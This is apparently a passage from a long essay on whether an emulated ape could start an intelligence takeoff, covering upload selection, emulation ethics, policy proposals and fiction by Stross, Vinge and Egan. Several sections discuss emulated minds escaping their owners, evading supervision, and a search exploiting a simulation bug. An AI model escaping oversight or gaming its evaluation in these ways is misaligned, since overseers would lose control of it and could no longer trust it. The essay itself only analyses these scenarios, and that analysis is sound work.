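Templeton's enhanced ape might have human parents, who would presumably try to teach it human values. Early experience clearly matters. Young foxes have a limited period in which they learn whom to treat as companions, and Lord and colleagues note that breeding for tameness changed the timing of this period. An ape emulation would probably have a similar period, and its owners would have to use it well, because they could repeat it only by going back to an earlier copy. The wide variation among Bryon and colleagues' zoo groups also suggests that an ape's companions affect how aggressive it becomes.

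But upbringing hasn't made chimpanzees safe. Travis, a chimpanzee raised in a family home in Connecticut, appeared in television advertisements and could use a key, and in 2009 he mauled and nearly killed a friend of his owner. One case can't show how often this happens, but the danger is one reason zoos keep adult chimpanzees behind barriers. Herrmann and colleagues also found that apes learn much less than children do by watching others, so an ape would probably absorb fewer of its parents' values. An owner could try to give the ape a child's readiness to learn from people. That might improve its values more than any selection for tameness, and it would also make the ape more capable.

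### Starting from a person instead

Most people who have thought about the first upload's values assume that it will be a human. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask whom to upload first and consider only people. They expect the copy to become superintelligent, and think the person's original character will determine how well that goes. They propose a volunteer aged 21 to 65 who avoids conflict, values close relationships and has long been content with life. This person should also care about the welfare of others and of nature, and have little interest in power. A training period like the one NASA gave its early astronauts would let the team get to know each volunteer. Members of the project and their families could not apply, because they might feel pressured to.

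Feygin and colleagues also want somebody who values personal achievement, because such people tend to be satisfied with their lives. This makes their list harder to satisfy. In the theory they use, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, valuing achievement is closely related to valuing power and tends to conflict with concern for others.

An ape can't volunteer, but a project could still choose among apes. If the only legal source is an animal that dies in a zoo or sanctuary, its keepers will have known it for decades and could say whether it was calm or a bully. Only a human candidate could tell the project what they would do with more power, though they might not answer honestly.

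A human emulation might not deserve much trust either. The forum essay points out that the risks of early scanning would attract volunteers who are less cautious than one would want in a mind about to modify itself. Nobody has yet had the power of an upload that could copy itself at will. A person earns a good record as a colleague and neighbour while other people can say no to them, so that record may not predict how they would use such power.

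Isolation could also change an upload. One commenter on the essay worried that long periods with little company could harm an upload's mental health. The essay's author replied that people evolved in small bands, so a few uploads running together should be enough. That works only if the project can afford to run several, at $40,000 an hour each.

Copying errors are harder to rule out. A scan might capture a person's memories and reasoning but miss some of the chemistry that regulates mood. The copy could then pass an interview while caring less about other people than the original did. Friends of the original might notice, and the copy might report that something felt wrong, whereas the makers of an ape emulation could judge it only by its behaviour.

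Feygin and colleagues think an upload will probably turn malicious at some point, because it never dies. If the chance of that were 1% in each year of its experience, the cumulative chance would reach 50% after 69 years. An upload running at five times normal speed would experience those 69 years in about 14 calendar years. Their argument assumes that the risk never falls as the mind matures, but they give no evidence for this. The argument applies equally to an uploaded ape.

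Starting a takeoff with a human emulation has advantages, though it isn't safe. People can examine a candidate's values in advance and discuss any changes with the copy. Even a badly chosen person understands what other people would lose.

### How the emulated animals would be treated

An enhanced ape's attitude to people might depend partly on how they had treated it. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes that people assume an emulation may have whatever mental properties its original had, and treat it accordingly. Gizmodo reports the example of a virtual mouse, which should get a virtual painkiller if a real mouse would need a real one.

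The principle would rule out most of Templeton's plan if it were applied to apes. No ethics committee would let a laboratory rear a thousand altered chimpanzees and discard 999 of them. Templeton's scenario works only if people treat the copy as software while they experiment on it, even though it is valuable only because it closely resembles an ape.

Safety measures can conflict with good treatment too. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine that during a long pause in AI development, a company emulates flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and then builds a human emulation called Emma. The company starts with an average of thousands of brain scans and adjusts it by trial and error. For the equivalent of about a million years of brain activity, Emma's mental state resembles dreaming or psychosis. To make sure she isn't dangerous, the company confines and watches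 her, places her in simulated situations without telling her, and modifies her goals. Bradley and Saad argue that each of these measures would be a serious wrong if Emma's interests count morally. They want developers to delay creating such minds until there is a better way.

The owners of an emulated ape would face the same choice with less information, because the ape couldn't object in words until late in the process. It would also depend on them for everything it experienced. Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that conscious emulations would probably be vulnerable and that the ethics literature has paid too little attention to this.

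Templeton leaves open whether enhanced apes would thank people or hate them, and his only reason for expecting gratitude is that humans tend to feel indebted to those who made them. In the 1990s Frans de Waal found that captive chimpanzees also return favours, sharing food more readily with companions who had groomed them earlier in the day. But the Ngogo chimpanzees had groomed and patrolled for years with the chimpanzees they later attacked, so past kindness may count for little once an ape sees someone as an outsider.

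The surviving copy would remember only how its own line of ancestors was treated, and that line had won every round and presumably received most of the rewards. It would learn about the discarded copies from records, once it was intelligent enough to read them. It is hard to guess whether it would care about those copies, because they would be closer to it than any sibling but it would never have met them.

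### McCluskey's proposals

In *Uploaded Bonobos*, McCluskey considers stronger incentives for human uploading, so that people are uploaded before any bonobo becomes superhuman. He expects the date of the first human uploads to depend a good deal on whether the law makes clear who will own an upload's labour. Clear rules need political support, however, and legislators would be writing them while people still disputed whether uploads were persons. If they are, owning their labour looks a lot like slavery. Campaigning might reduce public hostility to human uploading, but McCluskey warns that careless campaigning could provoke a backlash and lengthen the delay. The incentives could also fail to change which species is uploaded first, because the same scanners and neuron models would work for apes.

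He doubts that limits on ownership would work, since a thief needs to copy the files only once. The forum essay gives another reason to want such limits. Slowing a search to limit value drift works only if everyone able to run one agrees, so the essay's author thinks that strict regulation or even a monopoly would be safer than wide access. That is the opposite of Templeton's open-source ape. With a monopoly, however, the holder's values would matter as much as the ape's.

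McCluskey's last proposal is to delay ape uploading. He dislikes it because most ways of doing so would also delay human uploading, and he hopes to be uploaded before ageing damages him too much. Current government limits on chimpanzee research delay human uploading much less, because projects can still practise on mice and monkeys before they scan a person. But those limits don't cover an ape that has died in a zoo, so a legislature that wanted to maintain the delay would have to regulate ape scans and the resulting emulations as well as research on living apes.

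## Animal uploads in fiction and what they can show

Science fiction depicted an enhanced ape long before anyone argued that one might start a takeoff. Templeton's 2001 essay cites Vernor Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), about a chimpanzee linked to a computer. Charles Stross published "Lobsters", about uploaded crustaceans, also in 2001. Readers can treat such stories as thought experiments, though neither author was making a forecast. They can ask which animal comes first, who makes it more capable, how long that takes and what the animal wants.

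### Stross's lobsters

"Lobsters" became the first chapter of Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a novel that follows a family through a takeoff. Its hero, Manfred Macx, thinks up business ideas and gives them away. In Amsterdam he gets a phone call from what seems to be a Russian intelligence service's AI that wants to defect. The caller turns out to be a group of uploads of California spiny lobsters. A private laboratory had copied the lobsters' nervous systems one neuron at a time, replacing each neuron with electrodes that delivered the output of a simulation. The copies had then escaped onto the internet.

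The lobsters want to get away from humans before the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding, and they ask Manfred to take them to the ocean. They have no plans to take over anything. Manfred had earlier suggested that the caller post a copy of itself on a file-sharing network, where nobody could delete it. The caller was horrified and replied, "Am not open source!" because it was afraid of losing its autonomy. Templeton's plan for an "open source" ape doesn't address this objection, which an emulation might well raise if it understood what publication meant.

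Manfred finds the lobsters a job running a self-replicating factory that an investor called Bob Franklin wants to build on a comet, too far away for anyone on Earth to control by radio. Sending people would cost too much, and Franklin doubts that anyone can program a good enough AI within the decade. In return, Franklin must have a copy of the lobsters transmitted towards the Andromeda galaxy as insurance. Manfred also insists that they get a contract of employment. He has already patented the idea of lobster-derived autopilots and given the rights away, so that Franklin can't just buy the software. He argues that treating uploaded lobsters as property could set a precedent for treating uploaded humans the same way.

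The laboratory's owner, Jim Bezier, has an incurable brain tumour, which Manfred thinks explains his interest in uploading. Bezier has already moved on to cats. He hopes to settle a tax bill by giving the Pentagon uploaded cats to guide its bombs, with software that makes each target look like a mouse or a bird. Manfred asks how anyone would like to wake up a thousand times inside a bomb, only to die again. He also thinks the owners will probably never let the cats run freely, because an intelligent, unsocialised cat would be too dangerous.

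Talwar and colleagues guided their rats with artificial rewards, whereas Bezier would control his cats with artificial prey, such as a false mouse to chase into a radar station. The owner of an emulation controls everything it senses, so he could use its natural drives without changing them or rewarding obedience. As with the rats, though, this method relies only on abilities the animal already has and doesn't make it smarter.

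The lobsters seem smarter than real lobsters. They speak broken English, break into a web server and negotiate with a stranger. Stross explains this by saying they absorbed an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. They also have a language program and a simulated neural network for logical inference. The caller says it learned English by creating a billion-node network and feeding it children's television. Franklin describes the whole system as about ten million neurons attached to a syntax engine and a poor knowledge base. A real lobster has roughly 100,000 neurons, so either the group contains about a hundred lobsters or most of those ten million neurons never belonged to a lobster.

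The language and the planning therefore come from ordinary software, and the lobsters contribute the wish to flee. Stross doesn't explain how the two are connected, which is the largest hidden assumption in the story. A lobster escapes by flicking its tail when something startles it, but that reflex doesn't identify the singularity as a danger or a telephone as a way out. Some part of the combined mind has to turn alarm in the lobster's neurons into a goal the planner can pursue, and the design of that part would largely determine what the mind wanted.

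The "digital sphinx", the worm connectome that learned to walk in a fly's body, raises the same problem. Its trained translator could probably have produced walking from almost any network. A good enough planner could likewise make the phone call to Manfred whether it was attached to a lobster, a cat or a random number generator. Engineers could now attach an animal emulation to a language model and get much better English than Stross's lobsters speak, but they would learn far more about the language model than about the animal.

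Stross's lobsters prosper later in the novel, but they don't undergo a takeoff. In the third chapter, by the end of the decade, they are living on an asteroid mining project and still depend on their old expert systems. A colony of them on a comet also helps to detect an apparently artificial signal from outside the solar system. Years afterwards, Manfred's robot cat, Aineko, decodes an alien message that fits the copy of the lobsters that Franklin's deal sent into space. Meanwhile, computing power grows because people and their machines keep building more of it, eventually taking planets apart for material, and the lobsters contribute little to this growth.

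*Accelerando* thus separates the two meanings of "first" more clearly than most of the non-fiction. Its first uploads are animals, and its takeoff would have happened without them. The characters disagree about when the singularity occurred. One dates it to the lobsters' release, another to the first internet connection in 1969, and a third thinks it hasn't happened yet. Manfred expects human uploads within a couple of years of the lobsters, but in the third chapter, several years later, uploading a person still isn't practical. The delay is technical, as one would expect when the first animal uploaded has such a small brain.

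### Vinge's chimpanzee

Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school. *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* reprints it with notes on how he came to write it. The story's chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, is a living animal rather than an emulation, and his brain exchanges signals with a powerful computer hidden in a military tunnel system. Researchers built the link to find out whether people could be given an encyclopaedic memory, and tried it on a chimpanzee first.

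To program Norman's computer, the researchers had connected it to the machine that holds all the US government's files, and they accidentally left it connected. Norman is bright but lazy, with the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, and he would rather read adventure stories than study history. He finds that he can remember anything in the files. Within six weeks he has taken in all of them, about 10¹⁵ bits. He learns that unauthorised use of secrets carries the death penalty, so he packs his favourite books and flees towards Canada.

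This story makes a better case that an ape could improve itself than any argument from Omohundro's drives. Norman wants to avoid homework, and his owners have left an enormous upgrade within reach. He doesn't study his own brain or decide that intelligence would serve his long-term goals. An emulated ape with network access might also pick up useful abilities without understanding what they were. But it would need an interface that made the new material usable. In the story, the researchers had already provided one by programming the computer to work the way the chimpanzee's mind does.

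In less than six hours Norman escapes from the most secure base in America, evades a large armed force and works out that the Soviet Union has a hidden spy ring. His mind then breaks down because he has gone more than about fifteen miles from the computer, which makes the delay in the link too long. Norman should not have noticed this delay, since a radio signal covers fifteen miles in about 80 microseconds, while signals take several milliseconds to cross a brain. Vinge's limit mainly serves the plot, because without it the army would have had trouble catching him.

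The ending is more relevant to the order in which species are emulated. The general in charge wants to stop the research before anyone tries it on a person. Then he learns that the Soviets have linked a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders intends to be next, and he decides that the Americans have to link a person first. An ape takeoff needs a period in which experiments are limited to animals, and military rivalry could end that period as soon as the first experiment succeeded.

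### A monkey and some mice

In *Transcendence*, a 2014 film directed by Wally Pfister, the gap between the first animal upload and the first human one is even shorter. A scientist uploads a rhesus monkey. Soon afterwards, an extremist shoots the AI researcher Will Caster with a radioactive bullet, and Caster's wife and a friend use the same method to upload him before he dies. The upload gets onto the internet almost immediately, makes a fortune, and within about two years has a huge underground computing centre and advanced nanotechnology.

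The film goes from monkey to human without uploading an ape in between, which is the more likely order under present research law. Caster is dying and his friends are willing to work in secret, so they upload him before anyone has time to improve the monkey upload. The only account of what the monkey experienced comes from a former assistant of the scientist. She says the uploaded monkey never ate, slept or took a breath, and she came to believe that it was screaming. A project that tested its scanning method on an animal without simulating the animal's body could cause similar distress and might not recognise it.

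In Asimov Press's *C57BL/6 (Beta)*, a very short story named after a common strain of laboratory mouse, scientists emulate every cell of a mouse's body in 2032. The emulation needs special chips, so only twelve copies are known to be running, seven at the US military and five at the National Institutes of Health. Military researchers look for drugs that keep mice awake, speed them up or enlarge their muscles. Academics delete every gene, alone and in combination, and publish about fifty papers a day. Soon they have cured ageing and cancer in mice, and eleven of them are involved in clinical trials with 2.3 million people.

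Nobody in the story tries to make the mouse smarter, although its owners have the tools. Lee's list of mutant mice doesn't show whether the effects of several mutations would add up, but testing gene combinations on an emulated mouse could. The military would have an obvious use for the answer. As in the story, owners may spend years making money or publishing papers from an animal emulation without starting the search that an ape takeoff requires.

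Its arithmetic is less convincing. A mouse has roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. Five emulators spending an hour on each pair would need more than 4,500 years.

There is also a rumour of a thirteenth copy. A student later posts all the files and chip designs on a public server for anyone to use, much as Templeton imagined for the ape, with a message that begins "I think I found a bug in this emulator". The story ends there, leaving the reader to wonder about the 2.3 million people. The bug also matters for a takeoff, because in a search over altered copies, some may score well by exploiting an error in the simulation. An experimenter could go through many generations before finding out that fixing the bug would erase the improvement.

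### Egan's crabs

Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008) is about digital creatures that are bred rather than scanned from real animals. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, buys a process for making extremely fast optical processors and uses one to run a small artificial world, which he fills with crab-like creatures called Phites. He wants them to become far more intelligent than people and then make him immortal, before a rival does the same.

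At first he improves them by selection. When one group discovers how to dissect its rivals alive and copy their organs, he keeps that group and the rivals and erases ten million others. After eighteen months the Phites can work out what other Phites know. By the end of the second year they are at least as intelligent as chimpanzees but have no language. He starves hundreds of millions of tribes to death before one develops it. When he then finds them talking about grief, he stops the killing, makes them immortal and ends births because the computer has no room for more.

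From then on he uses software to suppress some of their ideas and spread others. He encourages the Phites to edit their own brains, and they succeed by making thousands of small changes and noticing how each one feels. This is the crossover, and he can no longer supervise them, because the enhanced Phites speak a language that his staff can't decode in six months. He restarts the simulation anyway, because competitors are catching up, and persuades some Phites to remain unenhanced so that they can interpret. Within six days the Phites have invented computers. Once he gives them access to laboratory equipment, they catch up with human particle physics in about a day. They then create a small universe of their own and leave for it with his processors, burning him badly as they go.

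Cliff had expected gratitude, and in an early conversation he proposed selecting for it, but the Phites want children. He had altered their instinct to reproduce, but they went on trying out of habit and grief, and every major advance they make afterwards serves that aim. Selection for ability did not weaken the drive, which persisted in their culture even after Cliff edited it out of individuals. Similarly, an owner who removed an ape's concern with rank might find that the apes had already taught it to each other.

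Egan's invented world makes self-improvement much easier for the Phites than it would be for an ape. Their bodies are made of visible beads that they can rearrange by hand, and they have always built their young that way, so brain surgery extends a skill they already have. An emulated chimpanzee could rearrange its own brain only if somebody designed a way for it to do so.

The other feature is that the Phites can think millions of times faster than people. To run a brain simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds a million times faster than real time, a computer would have to finish each step in 0.1 nanoseconds. Light travels three centimetres in that time, so a signal could not cross Cliff's five-centimetre processor within one step. Phite brains might get by with fewer steps, but a copy of an ape's brain would not run at that speed even on his hardware. Without the speedup, the Phites'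 day of particle physics would take thousands of years.

### What a story is evidence of

In 2026 Stross commented on the fly models in *Sigh*, a thread he posted as cstross. He was responding to a popular article that called the work the first whole brain emulation, and he singled out its claim that "the wiring is the computation". He noted that the model lacks, among other things, the links from motor neurons to muscles and the fine structure of the branches on which neurons receive signals. He said the next step would be a mouse, whose brain he put at 560 times the size of the fly's, and he thought no ethics committee would approve a human upload at this point. When a reader remarked that the first animal was not a lobster, he replied that a 1990s simulation of the lobster's stomach ganglion had given him the idea for "Lobsters", which he wrote in 1997 and 1998.

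Stross was also delighted, because he thought the result "kinda-sorta validates" the premise of his next novel, in which people are reborn when technicians slice and image their brains and imprint them on an immature cortex. The fly model gives that premise very little support, since its synapses never change and nobody has read an individual's memories from a scan of any animal, let alone written them into a growing brain. Stross knows the subject better than most novelists, but he still seems to have taken a modest result as confirmation because it resembled a story he had already written.

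Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety writer, described the opposite mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). People who hear about advanced AI often bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They don't believe the films, but they treat them like past cases to learn from. Yudkowsky admits to making the same mistake. When someone cited a character in one of Vinge's novels as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't raise intelligence much, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's medical condition.

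He thinks the worst effect of borrowing other authors' imaginations is that people stop using their own. He also objects that a story can't express uncertainty. An author has to choose one animal, one owner and one ending, and every choice makes the whole less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent details and each has an even chance of being true, the chance of all ten is about one in a thousand. Yudkowsky puts this in terms of bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds:

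odds after the evidence = odds before × 2ⁿ

A scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might start at odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰. Raising those odds to one to four, where the scenario would begin to deserve attention, would take 98 bits of evidence. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether the scenario will happen has skipped finding nearly all of that evidence.

The same formula shows why the number of stories doesn't help. In three of these five works, an animal or animal-like mind escapes from its owners. Authors would write about escapes whether or not real emulations were likely to escape, because escapes make better stories, so these works don't change the odds that a real emulation would escape. A reviewer of "Crystal Nights", whom Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) quotes, points out that anyone who has read *Frankenstein* knows what happens to unethical creators. The genre determined Cliff's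 fate, whatever physics Egan chose.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that finding possibilities worth considering is part of the work, and stories can help with it. He says himself that the hardest part of a large problem is locating the right answer among all the candidates. A story is an unreliable way to search, since writers choose what is exciting, but readers can test the possibilities it raises by other means. They don't have to believe in Bezier's cats to see that an owner can deceive an emulation's senses, or in the leaked mouse to see that a search might exploit a bug. Both are claims about what could happen under stated conditions, and they would be just as sound in an essay. Bradley and Saad's invented human emulation, Emma, likewise helps readers judge whether a kind of treatment would be wrong, and the answer doesn't depend on how likely she is to exist.

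Readers can also separate a story's real facts from its invented ones. After Yudkowsky put an argument about AI into a fictional dialogue, a critic accused him of committing the fallacy he had described. A defender answered that the examples his character used were real. If the examples were real, they are as strong as evidence as they would be outside the dialogue, although the writer still decides how well the other side argues.

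Vinge's experience is the strongest evidence that writing fiction can produce useful ideas. He had intended to follow his chimpanzee story with one about the first enhanced human. When he tried something similar, his editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that an author can't extrapolate past the point where minds greater than his own appear, and this became his idea of the technological singularity. He later recognised that earlier writers on machine intelligence, such as I. J. Good, had already circulated much of the idea, but trying to write the story had shown him where his own forecasting failed.

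He also explains in his notes why the story is about a chimpanzee. He had planned to write about a man, with chimpanzees only as the preliminary experiment, but when he described the plot to his younger sister, she told him that apart from the chimpanzee it sounded pretty dull. Thirty-five years after the story was published, Templeton cited it in the essay that first argued for an ape takeoff. Templeton had other reasons for his view that don't depend on the story, but part of the idea's appeal may be that an ape makes better fiction.
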